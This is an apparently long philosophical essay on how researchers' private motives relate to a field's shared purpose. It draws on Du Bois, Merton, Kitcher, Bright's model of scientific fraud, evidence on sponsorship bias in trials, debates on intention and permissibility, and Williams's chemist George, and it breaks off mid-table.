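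A field's purpose has to be more specific than Rawls's general principles and more general than Sunstein's particular decisions. Almost everyone could accept "improve human life" because it rules out almost nothing, while "get this vaccine approved" stops being useful once regulators approve the vaccine. "Prevent infectious disease" is specific enough to judge a trial by, and people can work on it for generations.

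A purpose should also give people who reject a participant's private premises *sufficient* reason to support it, not just some reason. *Existential risk as common cause*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people with almost any values have a reason to prevent extinction, because art, friendship and justice would all end with us. The post concedes that this makes preventing extinction a *priority* only if extinction is fairly likely to happen fairly soon and people can do something about it. It also lists people it may not persuade, including egoists, people who put those close to them first, and people who think that life is bad overall. A purpose passes this test if people who doubt the private premises would still find it worth their taxes or their working hours. Benson-Tilsen's demand that advocates defend reprogenetics on its own terms is a version of the same test.

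The people a field affects must be able to accept its purpose, even if they never join. No field could proceed if each of them had a veto, so it helps to follow Rawls and count only *reasonable* people. According to *Political Liberalism*, lecture notes from Pomona College, such people will cooperate on terms that all can accept, provided others do the same, and they recognise how hard it is to know the best way to live. Rawls was writing about constitutions, which people can't easily opt out of. Most people can ignore palaeontology, so palaeontologists need less public acceptance than vaccine researchers do. The Berkeley museum would easily meet this standard if only humans counted, but Star and Griesemer list the animals among its participants, and the animals clearly did not agree to become specimens.

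Finally, a purpose should set limits that other people can check, since they can't observe a participant's reasons. Grinnell could check a collector's notebook for the habitat and time of capture, whatever the collector thought about Darwin.

### Common-ground goals for preventing extreme suffering

Teo Ajantaival, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, has proposed something similar for people with the very unusual aim of reducing *s-risks*, which are risks that the future will contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. Many of those who most want to reduce s-risks think that at least some future suffering is so bad that nothing could make up for it, and plenty of others disagree. The work is also discouraging, because it is abstract and endless, and someone who does it well may have nothing to show for it.

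In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) suggests organising the work around "positive proxies", which are goals that would reduce s-risks and that people with other priorities also want. Similarly, a doctor can recommend exercise without knowing which disease it will prevent. Ajantaival's proxies include more inclusive moral concern, cooperative norms for new technologies, restraints on sadistic and vengeful tendencies among the powerful, less fanaticism and less escalation of conflict, and institutions better at finding out what is true.

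Most of these goals give sufficient reason to people who have never heard of s-risks. For example, someone who cares only about the next few years still has excellent reason to keep a sadist from commanding an army. It is less clear that everyone affected could accept all of the goals. One of them is "optimally inclusive moral concern", and one of the failings that Ajantaival wants to correct is the neglect of non-human beings, so a pig farmer could reasonably ask what "optimally" will mean for his farm. Every political party could support efforts "to counter harmful societal trends", because the phrase doesn't specify which trends are harmful and each party would interpret it differently.

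The proposal is weakest at setting limits that others can check. Ajantaival calls measurability perhaps the most fundamental reason for having proxies, yet the list includes no measures. Ajantaival also warns against over-optimising for a proxy, since it is never quite the actual goal. This is good advice for someone who wants to reduce s-risks, but it should worry their partners, who signed up for the proxy and would lose out if a colleague abandoned it whenever it stopped reducing s-risks. A narrower purpose would be safer, such as a rule that no single person can order a nuclear launch. An s-risk researcher, a general and a pacifist could all want that rule, and an inspector could check whether a country follows it.

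The common-ground list also leaves out some aims of people who focus on s-risks. Ajantaival first gives a similar list for them, which includes expanding the movement to reduce s-risks and persuading people to give more priority to preventing suffering. The common-ground list omits recruitment and replaces priority for suffering with inclusive concern, which a person could have while caring about joy just as much as about pain. Ajantaival publishes both lists side by side, so nobody is deceived. But a person who joined a project on better institutions mainly to recruit colleagues to the s-risk movement would be working from the s-risk list while her colleagues worked from the common-ground one.

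### When people's reasons pull apart

A broad purpose can hide disagreement, as in work on the future of humanity. Ajantaival says that virtually all views can agree on reducing s-risks if all else is equal, but limits the claim to "non-extinctionist" efforts. The limit is necessary because human extinction would prevent many of the worst futures along with the good ones. Ajantaival compares only preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery in which some of the prizes are horrific. People who expect a good future will want to prevent extinction, but people who mainly fear the worst outcomes may not. In the comments on *Existential risk as common cause*, one reader noted that the post's argument also works in reverse, since extinction would end cruelty and injustice as well as art. The post warns that this kind of convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade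 themselves or others.

This objection is right about some purposes, depending on what people disagree about. Ruth and Tom don't need to agree on whether the colour or the mildew was worse, but if they haven't chosen between grey and yellow by the time they open the tins, their agreement to paint the house was of little use. People who are choosing a purpose should therefore look for any decision on which their reasons would favour different choices, and either settle it in advance or say openly that their agreement doesn't cover it. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about s-risks could work together to prevent wars while taking no joint position on settling other planets, which might help humanity survive but might also spread suffering beyond Earth.

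People can also stop wanting the same thing halfway through. Suppose Tom discovers that a leaking gutter is causing the mildew. Once he fixes the gutter, he has no reason to paint, and by Bratman's fourth condition Ruth's intention to paint *with him* should lapse too. Someone who works in a field for an outside reason can always lose her reason to stay in the same way, because new evidence about the risk she cares about may show that she should work elsewhere, even if the field is going well.

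People who come to value the purpose itself will stay when their other interests change, as Rawls's citizens in an overlapping consensus keep to its principles when the balance of power shifts. But nobody can make a colleague value something. The Berkeley museum had a more practical protection, because each contribution remained useful after the contributor had gone. If a trapper sold one skin and never came back, the museum still had the skin. Grinnell died in 1939 without writing the major book on evolution he had outlined. But he had designed the records for scientists who would arrive long after him, and they could use his specimens whether or not they accepted his theory. A project is much more vulnerable to a departure if only one person knows how the data was collected and that person is there for reasons of her own.

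Some agreements should end. It would be odd to insist that Tom spend his summer painting a wall that no longer bothers him, though Ruth can fairly complain if he let her buy all the paint before backing out.

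## How private aims change the work

A participant who never thinks of leaving may still do the work badly if she hopes for a particular answer. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois studied the condition of Black Americans a generation after slavery, and he badly wanted his findings to help improve it. Yet in *The Study of the Negro Problems* (1898) he told researchers not to make reform their immediate object. He wrote that science "has but one simple aim: the discovery of truth", and that giving it a second aim would tend to defeat both.

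Du Bois criticized much of the research on Black Americans. One writer would visit a good Southern school and infer that eight million Black Americans were advancing, while another would see the slums of one city and infer that they were degenerating. A then-recent book based part of its argument about the physical condition of all eight million on the measurements of fifteen boys in a New York reformatory. Du Bois thought the worst cause was the bias of writers who had made up their minds before they began. He included his own side in this criticism, writing that readers too often had to disregard the testimony of Black people and their friends because of its obvious prejudice.

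Reform would suffer too, because it depends on people believing the research. Du Bois expected Southerners, black and white, to suspect that any study served a scheme for something like racial "amalgamation", political corruption or deportation to Africa. People who suspected this would not let researchers work undisturbed, and politicians of different parties could hardly use the results.

### How Du Bois could want reform and forbid it

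In *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2017), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright explains how these views fit together. The *mediate* aim of science is the purpose for which a society should give it people and money, which for Du Bois was to help democracies make good decisions. The *immediate* aim is what should motivate scientists while they work, and Du Bois thought this should be only the wish to discover and spread the truth. In the terms used here, reform could be a scientist's background motive and part of the field's collective purpose, but not a working aim. Benson-Tilsen's motivational firewall is nearly the same rule.

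Du Bois wanted scientists to be motivated only by curiosity while they worked, and to report a conclusion only because the evidence supports it, whatever they expect people to do with it. The second demand is more practical because other people can partly check it by looking at the evidence, while nobody can check a scientist's motives. His own sociological laboratory seems to have been less strict about curiosity. Its researchers wrote in their reports that truth was "not our sole object" and that they also wanted to present it in a form that would help reform. Reform could therefore influence how they presented a finding, as long as it did not change the finding itself.

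Bright accepts some of Du Bois's argument and doubts the rest. Du Bois thought that scientists with other motives lie and omit more, and his best example was the American historians who wrote about the Civil War and its aftermath. They softened the past to promote harmony and guide policy, and they got a great deal wrong, including the part slavery played in the South's decision to secede. Because those historians mostly shared one bias, their failure is strong evidence about professions like theirs, but much weaker evidence about a profession whose members have different biases. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that scientists with different values can do better than neutral ones, because each will criticise assumptions that the others miss. Bright also thinks Du Bois never properly supported his claim that the public distrusts scientists with mixed motives, though Bright finds the claim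 plausible.

Du Bois's argument about who should make decisions is the part of his case that has lasted best. He defended votes for women partly by arguing that no man can know women's wants as well as women do, and he thought democracies decide well when many people pool what they know. A scientist who hides a finding because it might lead to bad policy makes the decision alone, using only her own experience, when publishing it would let many other people contribute theirs.

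### Checks that work on any motive

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), Merton listed disinterestedness among the norms of science but warned readers not to confuse it with altruism. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists have more integrity than other people. He argued that scientists differ in working under a system that controls "a wide range of motives". A chemist's rivals, for example, can test her claims and gain by exposing a false one, so she has a selfish reason to behave as a disinterested person would.

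Someone with an attractive motive can also violate Merton's norms. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist, left important discoveries unpublished, though publishing them out of vanity would have served science better. Merton allows that Cavendish may have acted out of modesty, but calls the modesty "seriously misplaced" because discoveries belong to everyone.

Merton's argument implies that private aims do the least damage where competent colleagues examine the results. He thought scientists had less room to deceive than doctors and lawyers, who deal mostly with clients who can't judge their work. He expected deception to become easier in science too whenever a scientist bypasses other experts and appeals to the public. A person who joins a field to spread a message will often want to appeal to the public in this way.

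Merton's confidence rested partly on what he called the virtual absence of fraud in the history of science, a claim few people would make today. His explanation depends on scientists repeating one another's work. If they don't, a scientist will fear exposure only as much as she thinks someone might check hers.

### Ten researchers and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher went further than Merton and argued that impure motives can make a field better at finding the truth. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. Because the chemists are all rational, they all use X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved.

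Numbers make the difficulty easier to see. Suppose ten researchers want a vaccine against a new virus. Method A works only if the virus enters cells by one route, and method B works only if it enters by another, so at most one of them can succeed. With $n$ people on A and $m$ on B, the chances of success are

$$p_A(n) = 0.6(1-2^{-n}), \qquad p_B(m) = 0.3(1-2^{-m}).$$

However many people join, A's chance never exceeds 60% and B's never exceeds 30%. Each new person closes half the remaining gap to that limit. The first person on A brings its chance to 30%, the second brings it to 45%, and the tenth adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

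If each researcher simply picks the likelier method, all ten work on A and the field succeeds 59.9% of the time. Now suppose they care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Following Kitcher's rule, a researcher on A will move to B whenever

$$\frac{p_B(m+1)}{m+1} > \frac{p_A(n)}{n}.$$

| Researchers on A and B | Chance that the field succeeds | Each A researcher's chance of the prize | Each B researcher's chance of the prize |
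|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | none there |
| 9 and 1 | 74.9% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 82.3% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 85.8% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 87.2% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 87.2% | 11.6% | 5.8% |

When all ten people are on A, the first to leave for B raises her chance of the prize from 6% to 15%. Two more then have reason to follow her. The movement stops with seven on A and three on B, because switching would now lower anyone's chance. It would fall from 8.5% to 7.0% for someone who left A and became one of four on B, and from 8.8% to 7.5% for someone who left B and became one of eight on A.

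The prize-seekers raise the field's chance of success from about 60% to about 86%, though none of them cares whether the vaccine exists. This is slightly below the best possible result, about 87%, because a fourth person on B would mostly take credit that the other three could already expect. The size of the gain depends on assuming that the two methods can't both work. If their chances were independent, the same seven-three split would succeed about 70% of the time, still well above 60%.

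The single-minded researchers did badly because each asked which method was more likely to work *in her own hands*, so the example doesn't show that greed works better than idealism. A researcher who wanted the field to succeed, and didn't mind who got there, would look at the table and move to B. She would also move at 7 and 3, where a prize-seeker would stay put. Kitcher considers such people but thinks it is a lot to ask of real scientists to pursue an approach they regard as inferior. Loyalty to a friend's theory, stubbornness or a political cause might have the same effect. In the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that continents could not move, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

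Ambition doesn't always spread people across methods. Suppose method B needs four people to reach its full 30% chance of success, and one person working alone has less than a 5% chance (4.7% under Kitcher's second type of formula). Nobody will leave method A on their own, because each of the ten people there has a 6% chance of the prize. If two people left together, each would have a 7.5% chance. Kitcher therefore sees some use in powerful laboratory directors, who can take their graduate students with them when they change methods.

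Scientists do have something like Kitcher's prize, but it is harsher. The *priority rule* gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains the rule as a way of distributing researchers to benefit society as much as possible. He thinks it suits science because a second success usually adds little. Once somebody has worked out the molecule's structure, working it out again hardly helps. The argument is weaker for vaccines, since a second vaccine can be very useful when the first is scarce.

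Ambition also works less well as a motive for checking results. If being second earns no credit, an ambitious researcher has little reason to repeat someone else's experiment, and Merton's system relied on such checks.

These models are more useful for showing that an outcome is possible than for predicting it. When Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed some of the simplifying assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, they sometimes got the opposite result. The vaccine example can easily go wrong too. If all ten researchers notice on the same morning that nobody is working on B, and all switch, the field's chance of success drops to 30%, which is lower than if they had ignored the prize.

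### Why a truth-seeker might lie

A prize also gives people a reason to cheat. Some reformers have proposed making scientists care more about getting things right, but *On fraud* (Bright 2016) argues that this could produce more fraud.

In Bright's model, each scholar's research points to one of several answers. Each scholar then publishes an answer, honestly or not, and the community adopts one by something like a vote. Suppose three laboratories test whether a vaccine protects old people. One has published that it does and another that it doesn't, so the third paper will determine which answer the community adopts. Clara, who runs the third laboratory, found no protection in her trial, but she is convinced that the vaccine works and that a faulty freezer ruined her doses.

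If Clara wants only credit, either answer serves her equally well, because whichever she publishes will win by two to one, so even a slight risk of getting caught makes honesty her best choice. If she wants the field to believe the truth, she has a reason to publish a yes. Bright calls this a noble lie. It is also fraud, and Clara could risk her career to commit it because she believes it benefits everyone.

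Bright proves several general results of this kind, and one of them partly supports Du Bois. Suppose the other two laboratories had both published a yes. Clara could then report her odd result without changing what the field believes, so she would have no reason to lie if that were all she cared about. If she also wanted credit for being right, she would be tempted to falsify the result. Someone who wants both truth and credit has reason to lie in more kinds of situation than someone who wants only truth, so a double aim is worse by this measure.

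Another, more worrying result is that people who care only about credit may gain a reason to lie if they come to care about truth as well. This can happen when they are able to sway their field, and they lose a reason to lie only when they aren't. Famous scientists, whose errors spread furthest, are therefore the most tempted. Clara would not be tempted if she always trusted her own experiments above everyone else's, but Bright doesn't recommend this because scientists who all did so would learn little from one another.

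The theorems count kinds of situation, not how often real scientists face them. If Clara's position is rare, caring about truth might still reduce fraud overall. The model also gives Clara fewer options than she would have in real life. In the model, she can publish one answer or another, but she can't publish her negative result with a page about the freezer. That page would tell readers everything she knows and let them judge, as Du Bois wanted. But readers may take it for an excuse, and if she expects them to, she will again be tempted to commit fraud.

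Good scientists have sometimes improved their data for the reader's benefit. Bright cites the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison on scientific atlases of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The atlas makers drew an ideal or typical specimen because they feared that an exact picture of a single specimen would mislead people about the species. Their colleagues approved, so they could do this openly, but a scientist who did the same today would probably have to hide it.

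### When the stakes seem enormous

A person who believes that humanity's survival depends on her field has far more to gain from a noble lie than Clara does. On Bostrom's conservative figures, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. If a researcher accepted this and thought a falsified paper had a one-in-a-million chance of achieving such a cut, she would value the paper at a hundred lives, and the risk to her career would hardly deter her.

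This calculation leaves out the possibility that she is wrong. Say that misleading the field would do as much harm as enlightening it would do good, and call that amount $V$. If she has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected value of a lie that decides the matter is

$$qV - (1-q)V = (2q-1)V.$$

If $q$ is below one half, higher stakes only make the lie worse. But the formula is alarming when $q$ is just above one half, because the higher the stakes, the less sure she has to be before lying looks worthwhile. At 55%, the lie is worth $0.1V$, which outweighs any personal risk if $V$ is large enough.

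Her opponents can make the same calculation. If people on each side of a dispute are 55% confident and think the stakes are enormous, each of them has a reason to falsify results, and anyone who knows how they think will stop believing their papers. The field would then have the least reliable evidence on the questions that matter most to its members. So a person who cares about the outcome, and not only about her own contribution to it, should want a firm rule that researchers report what they found regardless of the consequences, especially where she is most tempted to break it.

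Urgency is a better excuse than importance, and Du Bois came to take it seriously. Looking back on his career, he wrote that some situations had "shrieked" for action before anyone could have studied them properly. He compared himself to a bridge-builder who has to test the materials while building, and to a surgeon "probing blindly" because the patient will die if he waits. Bright reads him as accepting that people must sometimes adopt a hypothesis on less evidence than a scientist would normally want.

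That seems right about action. A government may sensibly order millions of doses of a vaccine that has a 30% chance of working, but it doesn't follow that a researcher should tell the government the vaccine works, since she can report the 30% chance. The philosopher Richard Rudner objected that even this involves a value judgement. She has to decide when her evidence for the 30% is good enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He had a point, but this is a smaller judgement than deciding whether to say the vaccine works, and she can show others how she reached her figure. Bright adds that an ideal can be worth aiming at even if no one ever fully meets it.

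High stakes may have a much better effect on what people choose to study. The person who cares more about the field's success than her own prize is the one who moves to method B when the ten researchers are split 7 and 3. She may also move for a reason nobody else in the field has, which makes it less likely that all ten will switch at once.

### Effects on the question, the method and the report

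Merton noted that a scientist's country may influence which problems she studies, but that this is separate from whether her results are valid. An unusual motive probably does the least harm when it affects only the choice of problem, because a question chosen for odd reasons can still be answered honestly. Du Bois, for example, picked his subject partly because he wanted reform.

But if almost everyone in a field has the same motive, whole subjects can go unstudied. Du Bois complained that scholars of slavery mainly wanted to know how it had affected white people. They traced the laws, the profits and the growth of anti-slavery feeling, and wrote almost nothing about the slaves' own institutions, religion or amusements. Even if each study was accurate, someone who read them all would still have had a badly distorted picture of slavery.

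Effects on method are easier to see in trials of psychotherapy, because the researchers often prefer one of the treatments they are comparing, a preference psychologists call *researcher allegiance*. It is hard to guard against, since therapists always know which treatment they are giving. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists ways it might affect results, including poor training of therapists, the investigator's enthusiasm and a failure to publish disappointing findings.

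Researchers' preferences tend to match their results, but that alone doesn't prove bias, because people may prefer a treatment that earlier trials showed to work. To distinguish between these explanations, Munder and colleagues pooled 79 direct comparisons from 48 studies of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, according to *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*. Researchers' allegiance to a treatment was more strongly associated with the outcome in methodologically weaker studies. If researchers simply preferred the better treatment, one would expect the association to be about as strong in the careful studies. The pattern fits the idea that preferences influence results more when a study is poorly designed, though the comparison was not itself an experiment.

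The damage is often to the treatment the researcher doesn't believe in. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* pools trials of humanistic therapy, a family of approaches that includes non-directive supportive counselling. The researchers favoured the rival treatment in a high proportion of these trials, and many trials tested a version of humanistic therapy that didn't count as a bona fide treatment. An earlier review of therapies for depression found supportive counselling as effective as the alternatives once the reviewers controlled for which treatment the researchers favoured.

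Private aims can affect people's work without any dishonesty. People tend to believe in their own methods, so a researcher comparing two therapies may train the therapists for the favored one more carefully without noticing. A teacher of reasoning who hopes students will come to share a particular worry could, just as unknowingly, choose examples that encourage it. A sensible remedy in psychotherapy research is to have each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side of the trial, so that researchers don't have to be neutral.

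Drug companies have a plainer interest, and researchers have measured its effects many times. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a review of 48 papers by Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence about medical treatments. In that review, industry-sponsored studies were more likely to find that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results as earlier reviews.

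*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). The odds of a favourable result were about 2.9 times as high with industry funding alone (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4). Some of this difference may have causes other than bias. A company that pays for a whole trial may test only the drugs it is most confident about, and doctors may be more likely to cite a trial that succeeded. We can't tell from these figures whether a favourable result reflects a good choice of drug or a biased test.

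Two smaller studies look more closely at what happens after the method is fixed. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examines reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others. Yet a standard checklist rated similar proportions of both groups as having a high risk of bias (three of the four and 20 of the 23), so it didn't detect whatever made the results differ. Industry-sponsored reviews were an estimated 17 times as likely to have favourable results, but with only four of them, anything from 2 to 127 times would fit the data.

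The other study, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, compares tests of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, in animals with clogged arteries. The drugs appeared more effective in the studies without industry money, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Even so, researchers with industry money drew conclusions that favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies, and those without it did so in 21 of 28. That difference could just about be due to chance. If it is real, the sponsors' interest had more effect on how researchers described their results than on the results themselves. A plausible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for trials in people, so an inflated result could lead it to waste a lot of money. A generous write-up of an accurate result carries little of that risk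 and may help to sell the drug.

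## Whether the reason for joining affects whether joining is right

Suppose a vaccine researcher wants national prestige, but this doesn't distort her work: she runs an honest trial and publishes whatever she finds. A colleague might still feel that she shouldn't work on vaccines for that reason. Many philosophers would answer that her reason is relevant to how we judge her but not to whether she may do the work. Others think that a person's intention can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong. Both sides have mostly argued about rescuers, doctors and bomber pilots. The problem is harder for careers, because a person may also join a field whose purpose she rejects.

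### Why a bad motive need not make an act wrong

Mill wrote that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid, and that betraying a friend's trust is a crime even if the aim is to help another friend. A clergyman named Davies objected with the example of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea to torture him. It would be strange to call that rescue morally right.

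Mill answered in a footnote to *Utilitarianism* that the tyrant's act is different because the rescue is only the first step of something far worse than leaving the man to drown. He distinguished a person's *intention*, what he wills to do, from his *motive*, the feeling that makes him will it. He held that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, and that the motive affects only our opinion of the person if it makes no difference to the act.

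A private aim can be either a motive or an intention in Mill's sense. The wish for national prestige does not change the researcher's trial, so it works like a motive. Someone who joins the same laboratory to steal a virus intends a further act. On Mill's account, she is already doing something different from the researcher on her first day, even if they both spend that day filling in the same safety forms.

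More recent philosophers have defended a similar view, and one can set out their argument in four steps:

1. An act is wrong only if something about it or its circumstances counts decisively against doing it.
2. The things that count include what the act will do to people, what they are entitled to and what the agent has promised.
3. The agent's own motive is not normally one of these things.
4. So if an act is permissible for someone with a good motive, it is normally permissible for someone in the same position with a bad one.

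Critics mostly attack the third step. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended it with a case that Cavanaugh (2016) discusses in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*. A dying patient in agony wants a drug that will relieve his pain but also kill him. The only available doctor hates him and would inject it for revenge. If her intention decided whether she may inject it, the patient would have to go on suffering, which Thomson thought could not be right. The doctor's hatred shows something bad about her, but it doesn't weaken the patient's reason to want the drug.

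T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why people are tempted to think that a person's reasons affect whether an act is right, first in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* and later in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). His explanation is that we use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterwards how someone decided. Suppose Dan breaks a promise for profit. Afterwards, we can criticise him for treating his own profit as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break it, the answer would have been that he had promised, not that he would be aiming at profit.

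Scanlon holds that a person's reasons mostly affect an act's *meaning*, its significance for the people involved. Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* illustrates this with a mafioso who pays for a meal only because he feels like showing off. The restaurant gets the money it is owed, so he does nothing wrong by paying, but the owner would be foolish to take the payment as a sign of respect.

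Kant cared much more about motives than Mill did, but he doesn't supply the missing objection either. He describes a shopkeeper who is honest with customers because honesty is good for trade. The philosopher David Velleman contrasts this shopkeeper with one who would rather cheat and refrains only because cheating is forbidden. Kant thought that only the second shopkeeper's act has *moral worth*, but the first's still accords with duty, and both give customers the right change. Requiring moral worth in Kant's sense would exclude people who work in a field merely because they enjoy it.

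### What defenders of double effect reply

An older tradition, going back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, gives intention a larger role. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to it. The good must be important enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* adds that plausible versions also require people to minimise the harm. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a military target although he knows that the blast will kill children in the hospital next door. Another bombs the same target because the blast will kill the children and frighten the enemy into surrender. Supporters of the doctrine say that only the first pilot may drop his bombs, even though both bombings cause the same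 harm.

Thomson found it absurd that a pilot should decide what he may do by examining his own intention. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that conscientious people don't do this, because they usually work out what is permissible before they form an intention. The second pilot already has an intention, so he may be asking whether he can drop the bombs in order to kill the children, and Thomson would agree that this aim doesn't justify dropping them. McMahan defends the importance of intention, but he thought its critics had probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers.

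Its defenders have tried to explain why intending harm is especially bad. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that someone who harms people by deliberately involving them in her plans presumes that they are available for her purposes. For example, a researcher might enrol volunteers in a trial that she expects to fail, because a public failure would discredit a method she opposes. Ralph Wedgwood argues instead that a person is more closely involved, as an agent, in a harm she intends than in one she merely foresees, so the reasons against causing the intended harm are stronger.

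Quinn's explanation may condemn too much. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that people can act for the reasons Quinn found offensive even when they do some of the acts the doctrine is supposed to permit. We also may not need Quinn's explanation to say what the researcher did wrong. She hid from the volunteers that she expected the trial to fail, and she would have wronged them in much the same way if she had hidden it to keep her salary.

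Cavanaugh defends double effect by asking how Thomson's doctor got into her position. Relieving pain is part of a doctor's job, and at some point she replaced that aim with revenge. She has put herself in a dilemma where she wrongs the patient whether or not she injects him. Scanlon had argued that permissibility applies only to things people can choose, and that they can't simply choose what to see as a reason. Cavanaugh can grant that the doctor can't stop hating her patient now, because she could have avoided hating him earlier.

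Cavanaugh is right that she has failed in her role. But the patient is still in pain, and if she asks us what to do, the sensible answer is to give the injection. If we call both options wrong, we will need another word for the one she should take.

Some acts, however, are partly defined by the intention behind them. In Lillehammer's example, someone tells a man's friends, in front of him, that he went out in the first round of a talent competition. This is true, and the friends would have found out anyway. If the speaker says it only to humiliate him, that intention seems to be what makes saying it wrong. So the third step of the argument probably has exceptions. Joining a field will rarely be one of them, though it might be if a man took a job in his ex-wife's laboratory purely to make her miserable.

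Even if double effect is correct, it gives little support to people who distrust outside motives, because it concerns intended harm. A researcher who wants prestige, a salary or a lower risk of human extinction usually doesn't intend to harm anyone.

### What a motive predicts

A motive can still be useful evidence of how someone will act. Mill thought motives mattered especially when they revealed a habitual disposition likely to lead to useful or hurtful acts, and Scanlon accepts that intentions have "predictive significance". Suppose two equally able people apply to run a vaccine trial. One wants patients to recover and the other wants her country to be first. If a foreign laboratory offers better data in exchange for joint credit, the second applicant has a reason to refuse that the first lacks. A hiring committee can consider this without thinking the second applicant was wrong to apply.

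She can make the same forecast about herself. Someone choosing a career has to guess how she will behave in situations nobody has described to her yet. Looking inward can help her do that, though it can't help a pilot learn about his target. If she knows she would cut corners to be first, that is a fact about the likely consequences of her joining, and both sides agree that consequences matter.

Other people may also rely on what they believe her intentions to be. In one of Scanlon's examples, someone describes the strategy for an election campaign to a close friend, not knowing that she plans to run for the same post. Wanting the post isn't wrong, but she shouldn't let him continue, because he is telling her things he would have kept private if he had known her plans. Colleagues in a laboratory often confide in each other in the same way.

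### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who has to decide whether to work in a field he thinks should not exist. George is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the post will probably go to another chemist who has no scruples and will push the research along faster.

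Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on well-being, find the case fairly easy. If George accepts, his family will be better off and the weapons will take longer to develop. His discomfort counts against accepting, but only a little compared with the harm the weapons could do.

Williams disagreed with the answer and with how easily utilitarians reach it. They hold George as responsible for what the keen chemist would do as for his own actions. George has built his life partly around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons, and utilitarians expect him to set them aside whenever other people's plans make that efficient. Williams thought this was an attack on George's *integrity*. But he did not think integrity always takes priority. In a companion case, Jim can save nineteen villagers from execution only by shooting a twentieth, who would otherwise die with them. As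 William MacAskill (2013) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, Williams thought Jim probably should shoot. He objected only that utilitarians make the choice look too simple.

One could reply that George's integrity matters less than the lives of people who might die if the research went faster. MacAskill grants Williams the case of George but thinks most careers are different. Many people have no deep commitment against working in a field such as finance. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for a petrochemical company because such companies damage the climate. But if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her salary, refusing it would go against her own concern for the climate. MacAskill's historical example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm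 but did it to support Marx.

Basing George's refusal on integrity also implies that the keen chemist, who isn't committed against these weapons as George is, lacks George's reason to refuse. But George thinks nobody should make them, because of what they do to the people who breathe them in. His objection is about the victims, so it matters whether his refusal does them any good.

### Someone else would do it

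MacAskill's *replaceability* argument suggests that refusing a job often does no good. In his example, Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, another applicant would take it and save nine. By accepting, she therefore saves one additional life a week, not ten.

The same comparison with a replacement applies to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she takes a job that someone else would have filled. As long as she causes no more pollution than that person would have, nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man.

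In George's case, the result of the subtraction depends heavily on what one leaves out. Suppose the keen chemist would do 10 units of harm a year in the post and George would do 7. George's acceptance then seems to prevent 3 units a year. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised this simple subtraction because it ignores the chain of replacements. If George accepts, the keen chemist might go to another weapons laboratory and do 2 units more harm there than whoever would otherwise have had that job. It is also possible that nobody would take the first post if George refused.

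| What happens | Harm done in the post | Extra harm done elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| George accepts | 7 | 2 | 9 |
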